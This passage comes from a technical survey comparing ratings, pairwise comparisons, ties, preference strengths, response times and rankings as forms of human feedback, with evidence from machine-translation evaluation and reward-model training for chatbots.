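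Comparisons also become less informative as the difference in quality between two items grows. Once nearly everyone prefers A to B, another vote for A adds almost no information about how much better A is.

| True difference | Information, relative to a tie | Comparison wins at equal time if σo² is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1.27σc² |
| 1 × σo | 69% | 0.88σc² |
| 2 × σo | 21% | 0.26σc² |
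| 3 × σo | 2% | 0.03σc² |

This fits Goldberger and Rudi's method, which starts with ratings and moves on to comparisons.

With more than two items, scores gain an advantage, because one score for A helps to place A against every other item. If labellers compare all pairs equally often and the values are close together, the rule becomes

σo² < 1.27 × [d / (d − 1)] × [time per score / time per comparison] × σc²

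For two items, this again gives a limit of 1.27σc² if a comparison takes as long as two scores. For a long list, the limit is that high only if a comparison takes no longer than a single score. If each comparison takes twice as long because labellers have to read two long texts first, the limit falls to about 0.64σc².

In the ages task, comparisons were more accurate than scores, but whether they were the better use of time depends on how many answers each group gave, which the papers don't report. Comparisons were wrong 13% of the time and sorted scores 17%. If all the pairs were about equally far apart, these rates imply that σo² was roughly 1.44σc². For ten photographs that far apart, the limit on σo² is about 0.88σc² when a comparison and a score take equally long. If comparers gave half as many answers as scorers, then a comparison took 0.89 times as long as a score, the limit is 0.99σc²,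 and scores win. If they gave equally many, a comparison took 0.44 times as long, the limit is about 1.98σc², and comparisons win. For the piano notes, the same calculation favours comparisons in both cases.

Shah's group recommends estimating the noise in both comparisons and scores from a few questions with known answers. This pilot should also record the time per answer rather than per session.

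### Personal scales

The difference between two scores is noisier when they come from different labellers, because some labellers are more lenient than others. If one labeller scores both A and B, their leniency adds the same amount to each score and cancels when the scores are subtracted. If random noise and leniency each have a variance of 1, scores from different labellers behave as if σc² were 2, and the break-even point for a close pair rises from 1.27 to 2.55. Comparisons avoid this problem because each labeller judges both items.

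*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) measured how well students agreed when rating and comparing machine translations of TED talks from German to English. Sixteen university students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 students compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with the option of no preference. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Standardising the ratings, by subtracting each student's average and dividing by the spread of that student's scores, raised their agreement to 0.28. Developers can do this without collecting more feedback, and there is no equivalent for comparisons.

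The students were more consistent with themselves when comparing, with an alpha of 0.51 on repeated questions against 0.40 for ratings, though with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. They also found comparing slightly easier. When the researchers dropped the least consistent students, agreement among the rest rose to 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. A later summary, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), gives only this last pair of numbers, which makes ratings look clearly more reliable. But the filter used a different cut-off for each group and kept eight raters and five comparers. Filtering out the most disputed translations instead put comparisons ahead, at 0.35 against 0.32, so overall the results favor neither method.

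Standardising corrects only for labellers who are generous or strict, or who use more or less of the scale. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, note that people's scales are usually more irregular than that, and that many researchers therefore believe only the order of the scores is worth keeping. But in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (2020), they prove that some methods using the scores always beat every method using only their order, even if an adversary distorts each labeller's scale without changing the order. This doesn't conflict with the Mechanical Turk experiments, because the proof concerns order taken from the scores, where the data processing inequality applies, and not comparisons that people make directly.

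A labeller's scale can also drift. A translator who notices a new kind of mistake halfway through a batch will probably mark later translations down for it, and many annotation tools don't let labellers go back and correct earlier scores.

### Seeing both items at once

Personal scales only partly explain why comparing can beat scoring, because seeing options side by side also changes what people notice. Psychologists call this joint evaluation, as opposed to separate evaluation, in which a person sees one option at a time. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz et al., 2026) gives three reasons to expect joint evaluation to work better for translations: a mistake in one version prompts the reader to look for it in the other, several versions show what is achievable, and the reader has to take in the source text only once.

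Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, provide direct evidence for the first reason. Professional translators evaluated news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German in three ways. In the first, they marked errors in one translation at a time, and a formula turned the errors into a score. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they only said whether one of two translations was better or much better, or whether the two were about the same. The same three translators judged a given translation in all three set-ups.

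When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately often marked it in only one. Their marking was 27% consistent for Chinese and 45% for German, compared with 68% and 79% when they saw the translations side by side. Scores built from separate markings can therefore show a difference in quality where there is none. Consistency also improved, to 47% and 64%, on translations they had not seen together, perhaps because the side-by-side work taught them what to look for. Timing may also have contributed, since the translators did the separate marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024.

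Agreement on which translation was better improved less. Alpha was 0.22 for Chinese and 0.23 for German when errors were marked in each translation separately. Marking them side by side raised it to 0.25 and 0.36, but simply choosing the better translation gave only 0.24 for both. The gain for German seems to have come mostly from looking for errors in both texts at once.

If seeing items together helps, developers could show them together and still ask for scores. Zouhar and colleagues tried this with professional translators, who marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each one from 0 to 100. When the screen showed three translations instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average disagreement between two translators fell from 20 points to 17. With two translations, the time fell almost as much, to 55.4 seconds, but disagreement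 fell by only 1 point, and the average difference between the same translator's repeated scores rose from 9.7 points to 14.1.

The translators also seem to have saved time by marking fewer errors, at least when they saw two translations. They marked 1.9 errors per passage with one translation and 1.3 with two, and the time per marked error rose slightly. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found a similar change in language models used as judges. Seeing translations side by side made three models better at ranking translation systems in most tests. The models missed more of the errors that human experts had marked, but a larger share of what they marked was right.

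Scores given side by side are also no longer strictly absolute. In Zouhar's study, every system's average was 5 to 11 points higher with two translations on the screen than with one. The worst system gained the most, rising from 58.0 to 68.7. A developer who switched from showing one translation to showing two halfway through a project would see scores rise even if quality hadn't changed.

### Ties

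A labeller who can't tell which of two items is better has to guess or declare a tie. The students in Kreutzer's study said pairs of similarly bad translations were especially hard to compare.

In the experiment by Song and colleagues, plain comparisons found a statistically significant difference in eight of ten pairs of systems, against six for each of the marking methods. Nobody knows the true order of the systems, so some of the extra differences may be false. Plain comparisons also tied more often, in 19% of cases for Chinese and 16% for German, against about 7% for separate scores. The researchers conclude that plain comparisons can miss subtle differences. In one German case, they leaned slightly towards one system while both marking methods found a significant advantage for the other. But this was an exception, and the ties don't appear to have made plain comparisons less sensitive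 overall. Song's team estimates that plain comparisons cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time.

### Ratings that taught more

Kreutzer's study goes beyond agreement and gives the best evidence for ratings. The researchers trained one reward model on the standardised ratings and another on the comparisons, then checked both against how much editing new translations needed to match a reference. The correlation had a strength of 0.22 for the ratings model and 0.13 for the comparisons model. They then used each reward model to train the translation system. The system's score on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

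Inconsistent human judgments don't explain the difference. The researchers also tried replacing the students with a formula that scored each translation against a reference, which made the labels perfectly consistent. Ratings still did better by about as much, with correlations of 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons, and BLEU scores of 28.2 and 27.8. The amount of data is a more likely cause, since the same translations yielded 800 rated items but only 400 compared pairs. The researchers had also chosen pairs that differed clearly in quality by an automatic measure, and comparing such pairs gives less information. They suspect that the reward models, especially those trained on comparisons, overfitted the small data set. The result is a good reason to prefer ratings when there are only a few hundred items to judge, but it doesn't show how the two forms would compare with equal labelling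 time or a much larger collection.

### Twenty years of changing the question

WMT, the annual machine translation evaluation, has switched between ratings and comparisons several times. It began in 2006 with five-point ratings and moved to rankings in 2007, in the hope of better agreement. About ten years later it adopted direct assessment, in which raters see one translation at a time and score it from 0 to 100 (*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, 2020). *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) attributes that change to the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of systems and reaches 1,128 with 48 systems.

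That objection is weaker than it looks, because labellers don't have to compare every pair. Shah and colleagues proved that comparing every item with one common item makes the error shrink at the same rate, up to a constant factor, as comparing all pairs. But if labellers compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the worst-case error grows much faster with the number of items.

As machine translation improved, direct assessment began to rank good human translations below machine output, and in 2021 WMT brought in experts who marked individual errors. The 2026 evaluation combined several of these ideas. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that it collected 102,060 annotated items, with people marking errors before giving a score. The organisers' report, listed in *Pearmut* (2026), calls the evaluation "contrastive" in its title, the term Zouhar's team uses for scoring translations side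 by side.

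## Ratings and comparisons of language model answers

Unlike a translator, who can check a translation against its source text, a labeller who judges a chatbot's answer often has nothing to check it against and must decide how much accuracy, tone and length matter. Whether the labeller is asked for a rating or a comparison can influence that decision, and a few studies have collected both for the same answers to measure how much.

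### How often the two forms disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected human judgments on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen other workers compared the pairs and could answer "equal". Four workers judged each answer and each pair, which gave 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons. The researchers pooled three workers' judgments per answer or pair, converted the ratings into a preference for the higher-scoring answer, and checked whether this matched the direct comparison.

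The two disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but it seems to have swapped the human figure with the one for GPT-3.5, which the team also used as a labeller.) A coin toss is the wrong comparison for this figure because each pair has three possible outcomes, and most of the disagreements involve a tie.

| | Compared as equal | First preferred | Second preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
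| Rated equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

In 45.0% of pairs, either ratings or comparisons produced a tie while the other produced a winner. They produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same answer 66% of the time.

Two answers can easily get the same rating because the scale has only seven points and about 80% of the answers scored above 4. Rounding may have added more ties. When the team measured agreement between workers, it averaged three scores and rounded to a whole number. If it did the same here, answers with averages of 5.7 and 6.3 would both be rounded to 6 and tie.

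It is fairer to compare the 59.4% disagreement with how often people disagree when the form of feedback stays the same. For comparisons, the team checked a fourth worker against the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so changing the form produced about as much disagreement as changing the worker. The form may still have some effect of its own, since the ratings and the comparisons each pooled three workers, which should have reduced the noise. But the 59.4% mostly reflects ties and ordinary disagreement between people.

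### What labellers rewarded in each form

According to the paper's abstract, people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing answers. The evidence for this is thin. The team asked separate groups of workers to explain their ratings and comparisons for 50 pairs, and the published example that mentions density supports the opposite conclusion.

In that example, the instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three workers who compared the answers chose the longer one, a rambling story about an orange, and one of those two called the shorter answer boring. The workers who rated the answers gave the shorter one 4, 4 and 5 and the longer one 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the longer one broke rules. In another pair, both answers were decent. The raters explained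 why each was good, while the workers comparing them looked for small differences and reached the opposite verdict.

These explanations suggest that people rating an answer check it against the instruction, while people comparing two answers look for differences between them. That would fit the translation studies, where seeing two texts together changed what people noticed. But the suggestion is based on only a handful of cases, and the full data show no preference for length in either ratings or comparisons. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

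### Testing a system in the form that trained it

Bansal and colleagues also trained two reward models, using GPT-3.5's labels because they had too few human ones. One model learned from about 24,600 ratings and the other from about 46,500 comparisons. Alpaca then generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and the answer each reward model scored highest was selected. People judged the selected answers against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, once by comparing and once by rating. The table shows how many percentage points higher the win rate was with each reward model than with a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

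| How people judged | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Human comparisons favoured the comparison-trained system, but human ratings put the rating-trained system ahead by only 0.7 points. That lead is within sampling error, since a win rate over 553 instructions has a standard error of about 2 points.

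With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model, each system did better when evaluated with the form of feedback used to train it. The rating-trained system won 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings, and the comparison-trained system won 47.3% to 43.9% under comparisons. However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so the reward models could have learned patterns specific to its labels in each form.

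Each model probably did better under its own form of feedback because each form gives slightly more weight to certain qualities. The reward model learns this preference, picking the best of 64 answers exaggerates it, and a judge using the same form rewards the same qualities. The training formula doesn't seem to be responsible, because each model still did better under its own form when the team converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both models with the same formula. A developer who trains and tests with the same form may therefore overestimate the improvement.

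The experiment can't show whether comparisons or ratings are better value for money. GPT-3.5's comparisons cost $600 and its ratings $150, and about half of the comparisons were ties, which the reward model couldn't use.

### Both forms from the same people

*HelpSteer2-Preference* matches the two kinds of judgment more closely, because the same labellers gave both. They first rated two answers to a prompt on the five scales described earlier, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better and explained why. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

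Three to five people judged most pairs. The Nvidia team kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and averaged them. It dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed by more than two steps, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs. This filtering raised agreement, measured by a weighted kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), from 0.49 to 0.88. Part of the rise comes simply from removing disagreement, and a new labeller would probably agree with the others much less.

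Here ratings and comparisons agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. This doesn't contradict the Alpaca study, because the two judgments aren't independent. A labeller who has just given two answers a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the one rated 2. The comparisons did add some detail, since labellers consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

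The team then trained reward models on each kind of label, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It used squared-error regression for the ratings and tried three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss for the comparisons. Δ denotes the predicted score of the preferred answer minus that of the other, σ the logistic function, and m the strength of preference, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better).

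| Version | Penalty | Penalty when Δ = 1 and m = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | −ln σ(Δ) | 0.31 |
| Margin | −ln σ(Δ − m) | 2.13 |
| Scaled | −m × ln σ(Δ) | 0.94 |

The margin version pushes the scores further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled version counts a "much better" judgement three times.

RewardBench, the test the team used, has 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two answers higher.

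| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1% |

Sampling error on this benchmark is around half a point, so the best ratings model and the best comparisons model perform about equally well. The team concludes that the form of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Training on comparisons without their strengths scored 1.5 points lower than training on ratings, and the scaled penalty closed most of that gap.

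To combine the two forms, the team first trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on the comparisons with the scaled penalty. Finally, it multiplied the change in the model's weights between these two stages by 1.52, a technique called ExPO. This last step added 0.4 points, but the team tried nearly 30 factors, and picking the best of so many can produce a small gain by luck. The combination also used more labels than either form alone, so its lead doesn't show that a mixture beats the same amount of labelling in one form. The final model ranked first among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

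The team also trained chatbots with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the comparisons to adjust the chatbot without a separate reward model. Recording the strength of preference made no visible difference on Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts. The plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9.

Ratings still had one advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. The regression model's scores stay close to the labellers' scale of 0 to 4, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. The best Bradley–Terry model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7, so they don't allow such a cut-off.

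### When gains and losses differ in size

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons alone can't reliably identify the best model, however many a developer collects. Suppose model A's answer to one prompt is worth 100 points more than model B's because it avoids a dangerous medical error, while B's answers to two other prompts are each worth 0.2 points more because they are worded slightly better. The comparisons record two wins for B and one for A.

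The proof generalises this example. Two developers may agree on the better answer to every prompt but care about the prompts to different degrees, so that one prefers model A overall and the other prefers model B. Their comparisons would be identical, so an algorithm that uses only comparisons must recommend the same model to both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a difference between two answers from how consistently people prefer one to the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that consistency doesn't measure importance, because nearly everyone will choose a text without a spelling mistake over the same text with one, just as nearly everyone will choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice. They also object that most data sets contain only one comparison per pair, so they can't be used to measure how consistently people choose between those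 two answers. The first objection is stronger. A reward model can learn from many similar pairs even if labellers judge each only once, but this won't help if labellers are equally sure about trivial and serious differences.

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue the opposite, that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. The two positions concern different tasks. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of 64 answers to a single prompt. But training a chatbot changes one set of weights that affects its answers to every prompt, and some answers may get worse as others improve. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during DPO training and found that 27% ended with a worse training penalty than they started with, although the average improved. To decide whether such a trade is worthwhile,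 we need to know how large the gains and losses are.

### Putting a price on an improvement

To measure those sizes, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. For some pairs, the labellers used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit instead of money. The researchers divided each labeller's prices by their spread so that labellers who named large sums wouldn't dominate. This assumes that every labeller sees the same range of importance, which may not be true.

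Training then minimizes the squared error between the stated price and the difference in the two answers' scores. Whitfill and Slocum applied this to DPO and call the result cardinal DPO. It predicted prices for held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. This is unsurprising because only cardinal DPO trains on prices, but it shows that the prices aren't pure noise.

Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers gave a preference and a price for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, cardinal DPO favoured the labeller's preferred model 90.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.3%. The methods disagreed in just 48 trials, where cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. Comparisons alone were therefore usually enough, but the prices helped when the methods disagreed. The result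 is weaker because the labellers may have reached their overall verdicts by adding up their own prices, and because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising.

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the labellers. Cardinal DPO's average reward was 50% higher than ordinary DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that prices would be worth collecting even if they cost ten times as much. But the simulated labeller gave exact differences, which no person can do.

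The third experiment trained a chatbot on the real prices.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out pairs, preferred answer favoured | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as the theory predicts. These differences have no error bars, though, and a gain of 2 to 4 points is hard to trust because the results depend heavily on the training penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the figures in the first row became 50.0% and 65.0%, and with a stronger one both were 34.0%.

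### Ties and "slightly better"

Developers rarely ask for a price. More often, they add options such as "slightly better" to a comparison, though they don't always use the replies. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected preferences at four levels of strength, merged the top two levels and discarded the rest.

Liu's team proposes giving each reply a number z between 0 and 1. "A is better" counts as 1, "A is slightly better" as 0.75, a tie as 0.5, and so on down to 0. With Δ now standing for the score of A minus the score of B, the penalty is

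−z × ln σ(Δ) − (1 − z) × ln σ(−Δ)

The penalty is smallest when σ(Δ) equals z. A tie therefore pulls the two scores together, "slightly better" pulls them towards a gap of 1.10, and "better" keeps pushing them apart. In the scaled penalty from HelpSteer2-Preference, "slightly better" also keeps pushing the scores apart, but with less force than "better".

Labellers need to know what these numbers stand for. Liu's team suggests telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. No labeller knows the true percentage, but the method only requires their replies to be right on average.

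Finer options reduce noise if labellers use them accurately. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A forced choice, scored 1 for A and 0 for B, has a variance of 0.16. If ties are allowed and scored 0.5, and labellers choose A 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, the average is the same but the variance is 0.06. With five options scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 0.75 means A is "slightly better", the variance can fall to 0.01. But if labellers choose "slightly better" too often, the average will be wrong, and collecting more replies won't correct it.

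Liu and colleagues tested the idea with labels they generated from a large reward model, so the labels met the assumption by design. They trained two small models and evaluated them on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five options | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie option. In a second experiment, the team kept the number of labels fixed and varied the share of ties. RewardBench accuracy showed no clear trend between 0% and 75% ties, then fell sharply at 100%, where a model can satisfy every label by giving all answers the same score. The researchers conclude that some ties help, but the results more safely support the weaker claim that a moderate share does no harm. That is still a reason to keep ties, since discarding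 them leaves less data.

A system that chooses its own questions needs more than these numbers. Expected information gain depends on the probability of each reply, and Liu's assumption fixes only the average. An older extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the Rao–Kupper model, supplies the missing probabilities:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + λ × exp(−Δ))
P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + λ × exp(Δ))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. When λ is 1 there are no ties, and a larger λ means labellers call more pairs equal. Liu's team considers the model needlessly complicated for training because a reward model doesn't have to predict ties.

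The earlier example of two hypotheses, in which either A or B is worth one point more, shows what the extra options can add. Suppose λ is 2, so labellers call 27% of these pairs equal. In the last row, they must choose a side for those pairs but may say "slightly".

| Options | Expected information gain |
| --- | --- |
| A or B | 0.160 bits |
| A, tie or B | 0.186 bits |
| A, slightly A, slightly B or B | 0.190 bits |

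Nearly all of the gain comes from separating close calls from clear ones. In this example, the four options give more information per second than a plain comparison if they add less than 19% to the labeller's time.

Ratings can also fail to separate items of similar quality. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes a language model that scored training documents one at a time. Its scores for carefully selected documents bunched together, so the researchers had it compare pairs instead, with each document appearing in seven comparisons. People could have this problem too as chatbots improve and give fewer plainly bad answers.

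### Inferring strength from response time

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so the time before a click may reveal the strength of a preference without an extra question. The usual model treats a decision as a build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in value, Δ, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary on either side. If both boundaries are at distance 1, then

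P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2Δ)), and average decision time = tanh(Δ) / Δ

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β at 2. The second adds information where choices have little left to give. When Δ rises from 3 to 5, the chance of picking the better option barely changes, from 99.8% to almost 100%. The average decision time falls by 40%, from 0.33 to 0.20 units.

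*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) develops a training method based on these formulas. It proves that, with linear rewards, the error of ordinary training grows exponentially with the size of the value differences, while the new method's error grows much more slowly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same decision model to reward models that adapt to a new person from a few examples. It proves that the person's values can't always be inferred from choices alone, but can be when response times are included.

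Both results depend on the decision model being right. Sawarni's team tested the method on artificial data and pairs of images, but simulated the choices and response times with that model's formulas. Real response times also include the time people take to view or read the options. That may be roughly constant for pairs of images, but for pairs of chatbot answers it varies with their length and difficulty.

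*ResponseRank* tested its method on response times from real people, using MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgments per pair. Because some workers are faster than others, the method ranks comparisons by speed within each worker's replies. It then trains the reward model to predict larger differences between the two answers' scores when the worker chose faster. The method matched ordinary training with only 61% to 83% as much data when the times were simulated, but it didn't help with the real times. The researchers suspect that the recorded times also covered other tasks, such as writing justifications.

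They then replaced speed with two other signals of strength. The workers' own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four workers raised it by 3.0 points. Agreement is therefore the better-supported signal for a developer with several labellers per pair, but it requires paying for the extra labels.

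### How long the labels took

None of the three studies in this section that compare ratings with comparisons measured how long labellers took on each. Bansal and colleagues paid workers $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 6,000 labels, or about 33 seconds per label if it all went on wages, but they don't separate ratings from comparisons in these figures. The main text of *HelpSteer2-Preference* gives no times. Whitfill and Slocum say only that, according to their labellers, stating a price took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. These studies therefore don't show which form gives more information per hour.

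*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) has the only proper measurement of how much time asking annotators extra questions adds. It logged how long they took to judge pairs of long answers to difficult questions. A plain comparison took 419 seconds, and one in which they also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455, or 9% longer. The researchers think the difference was small because most of the work was reading and thinking about the answers.

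If so, asking how much better an answer is should take little extra effort once a labeller has read both. This reasoning doesn't favour comparisons over ratings, because a labeller who rates a single answer reads only one. Some projects now collect several forms of feedback from each reading. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information, labellers compare two answers, mark whether each one leaks something sensitive or omits something necessary, and explain their choice.

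## How many items to put in one question

If reading takes up most of a labeller's time, developers can try to get more information from each reading by showing several items at once. The labeller then picks the best one or ranks the whole list. A longer list allows more possible replies, and the most bits a reply can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible replies. Picking the best of n items allows n replies, while ranking them allows n!. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking of four carries at most 4.6 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a comparison of two items.

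A reply reaches that maximum only if every reply was equally likely beforehand and the labeller never makes mistakes. To work out what real rankings are worth, we need a response model for lists.

### Ranking as repeated selection

The usual choice is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of selections. The labeller picks the best item, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. Each pick follows the Boltzmann formula, and the probability of the whole ranking is the product:

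P(ranking) = product over positions k of exp(βs(item k)) / [sum of exp(βs(item j)) over j = k, …, n]

Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The labeller picks A first with probability 0.67 and then B over C with probability 0.73, so they give the correct order 49% of the time.

A ranking of four items settles six pairs, so it is tempting to count it as six comparisons. But once the labeller has put A above B and B above C, the verdict on A and C adds nothing. The six verdicts also share their mistakes, because a labeller who misreads A will misplace it relative to all the others. For items of nearly equal value, the size of the discount follows from the Plackett–Luce formula. Measured by Fisher information, a ranking of n items is worth

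2 × [n − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)]

separate comparisons spread evenly over the pairs, while picking the best item is worth 2 − 2/n.

| Items | Maximum bits, pick / ranking | Pairs a ranking settles | Separate comparisons it is worth, pick / ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 3 | 1.6 / 2.6 | 3 | 1.33 / 2.3 |
| 4 | 2 / 4.6 | 6 | 1.50 / 3.8 |
| 8 | 3 / 15.3 | 28 | 1.75 / 10.6 |
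| 10 | 3.3 / 21.8 | 45 | 1.80 / 14.1 |

When the items are close in quality, picking the best one never gives more information than two pairwise comparisons, however long the list. Picking the best of ten implies nine comparisons, but they all depend on the same impression of the winner.

Even these discounted figures may be too high. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that, under the Plackett–Luce model, developers could fill a list with copies of A and B and get an independent comparison from each pair of copies. A person would notice the copies and rank them together. Answers sampled from one chatbot often share much of their content, so the Plackett–Luce model probably overstates how much developers learn from a ranking of them.

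### Labels, selections and rankings of words

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test of list length in *Beyond Labels*, measuring both how long people take and how fast a system learns. Their system learns to tell whether a word has a positive or negative connotation. It represents each word by 300 numbers from an existing language tool and looks for the boundary that best separates the two classes. The team assumes that words further from the boundary seem more strongly positive or negative, and found a roughly linear relationship of this kind in several sets of words and images. The system can therefore learn about the boundary even from a choice between two positive words.

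They tested three forms:

- Label: the labeller says whether one word is positive or negative.
- Selection: the labeller picks the most positive word in a list, or the most negative, and labels it.
- Ranking: the labeller puts the whole list in order and places a bar between the positive and negative words.

With four words, these forms allow 2, 8 and 120 replies, so they carry at most 1, 3 and 6.9 bits. (The paper's own table gives about 4.3 bits for ranking, which doesn't match its formula.)

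Simulated labellers gave the answers. For each word in a question, the program drew a score from a normal distribution, using that word's average and variance from a published sentiment list. It then labelled, picked or ranked the words by those scores. The paper calls this data crowdsourced, but the list it cites was computed from large collections of text. The table shows how many answers the system needed to classify 75% of words correctly, averaged over ten runs.

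| Form, with four words per list | Answers needed, words chosen at random | Answers needed, words chosen by the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | more than 2,000 | 1,310 |
| Selection | about 700 | 468 |
| Ranking | 315 | 191 |

When the system chose the words, labels needed 2.8 times as many answers as selection and 6.9 times as many as ranking. These ratios are close to the ratios of the maximum bits an answer can carry, though that may be partly luck, since noisy answers carry less.

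The team repeated the test on the beauty of more than 20,000 landscape photographs, this time simulating answers from scores given by members of an online photography community. Labels alone didn't reach 65% accuracy within 2,000 answers, while selection and ranking both reached it within about 900.

### Counting seconds instead of answers

To measure how long each type of question takes to answer, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited 101 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person answered 20 selection and 20 ranking questions about lists of two to eight words, plus a few check questions with obvious answers. The team dropped anyone who got a check question wrong, which left 83 people for selection and 63 for ranking. The ranking checks were stricter, because both the order and the position of the bar had to be right. Still, a developer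 who had to discard more than a third of the people doing the ranking would pay for a lot of work that the response times don't include.

The average time in seconds for a list of n words was

selection: 4.01 + 0.63n
ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n

Individual answer times varied a lot, and list length explained only 11% of the variation for selection and 37% for ranking. Questions from later in the learning process, which might be harder, didn't take longer to answer.

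Multiplying these times by the number of answers gives the total labour needed to reach 75% accuracy.

| Form, with four words per list | Answers | Seconds per answer | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | 1,310 | 4.37 | 95 minutes |
| Selection | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Ranking | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

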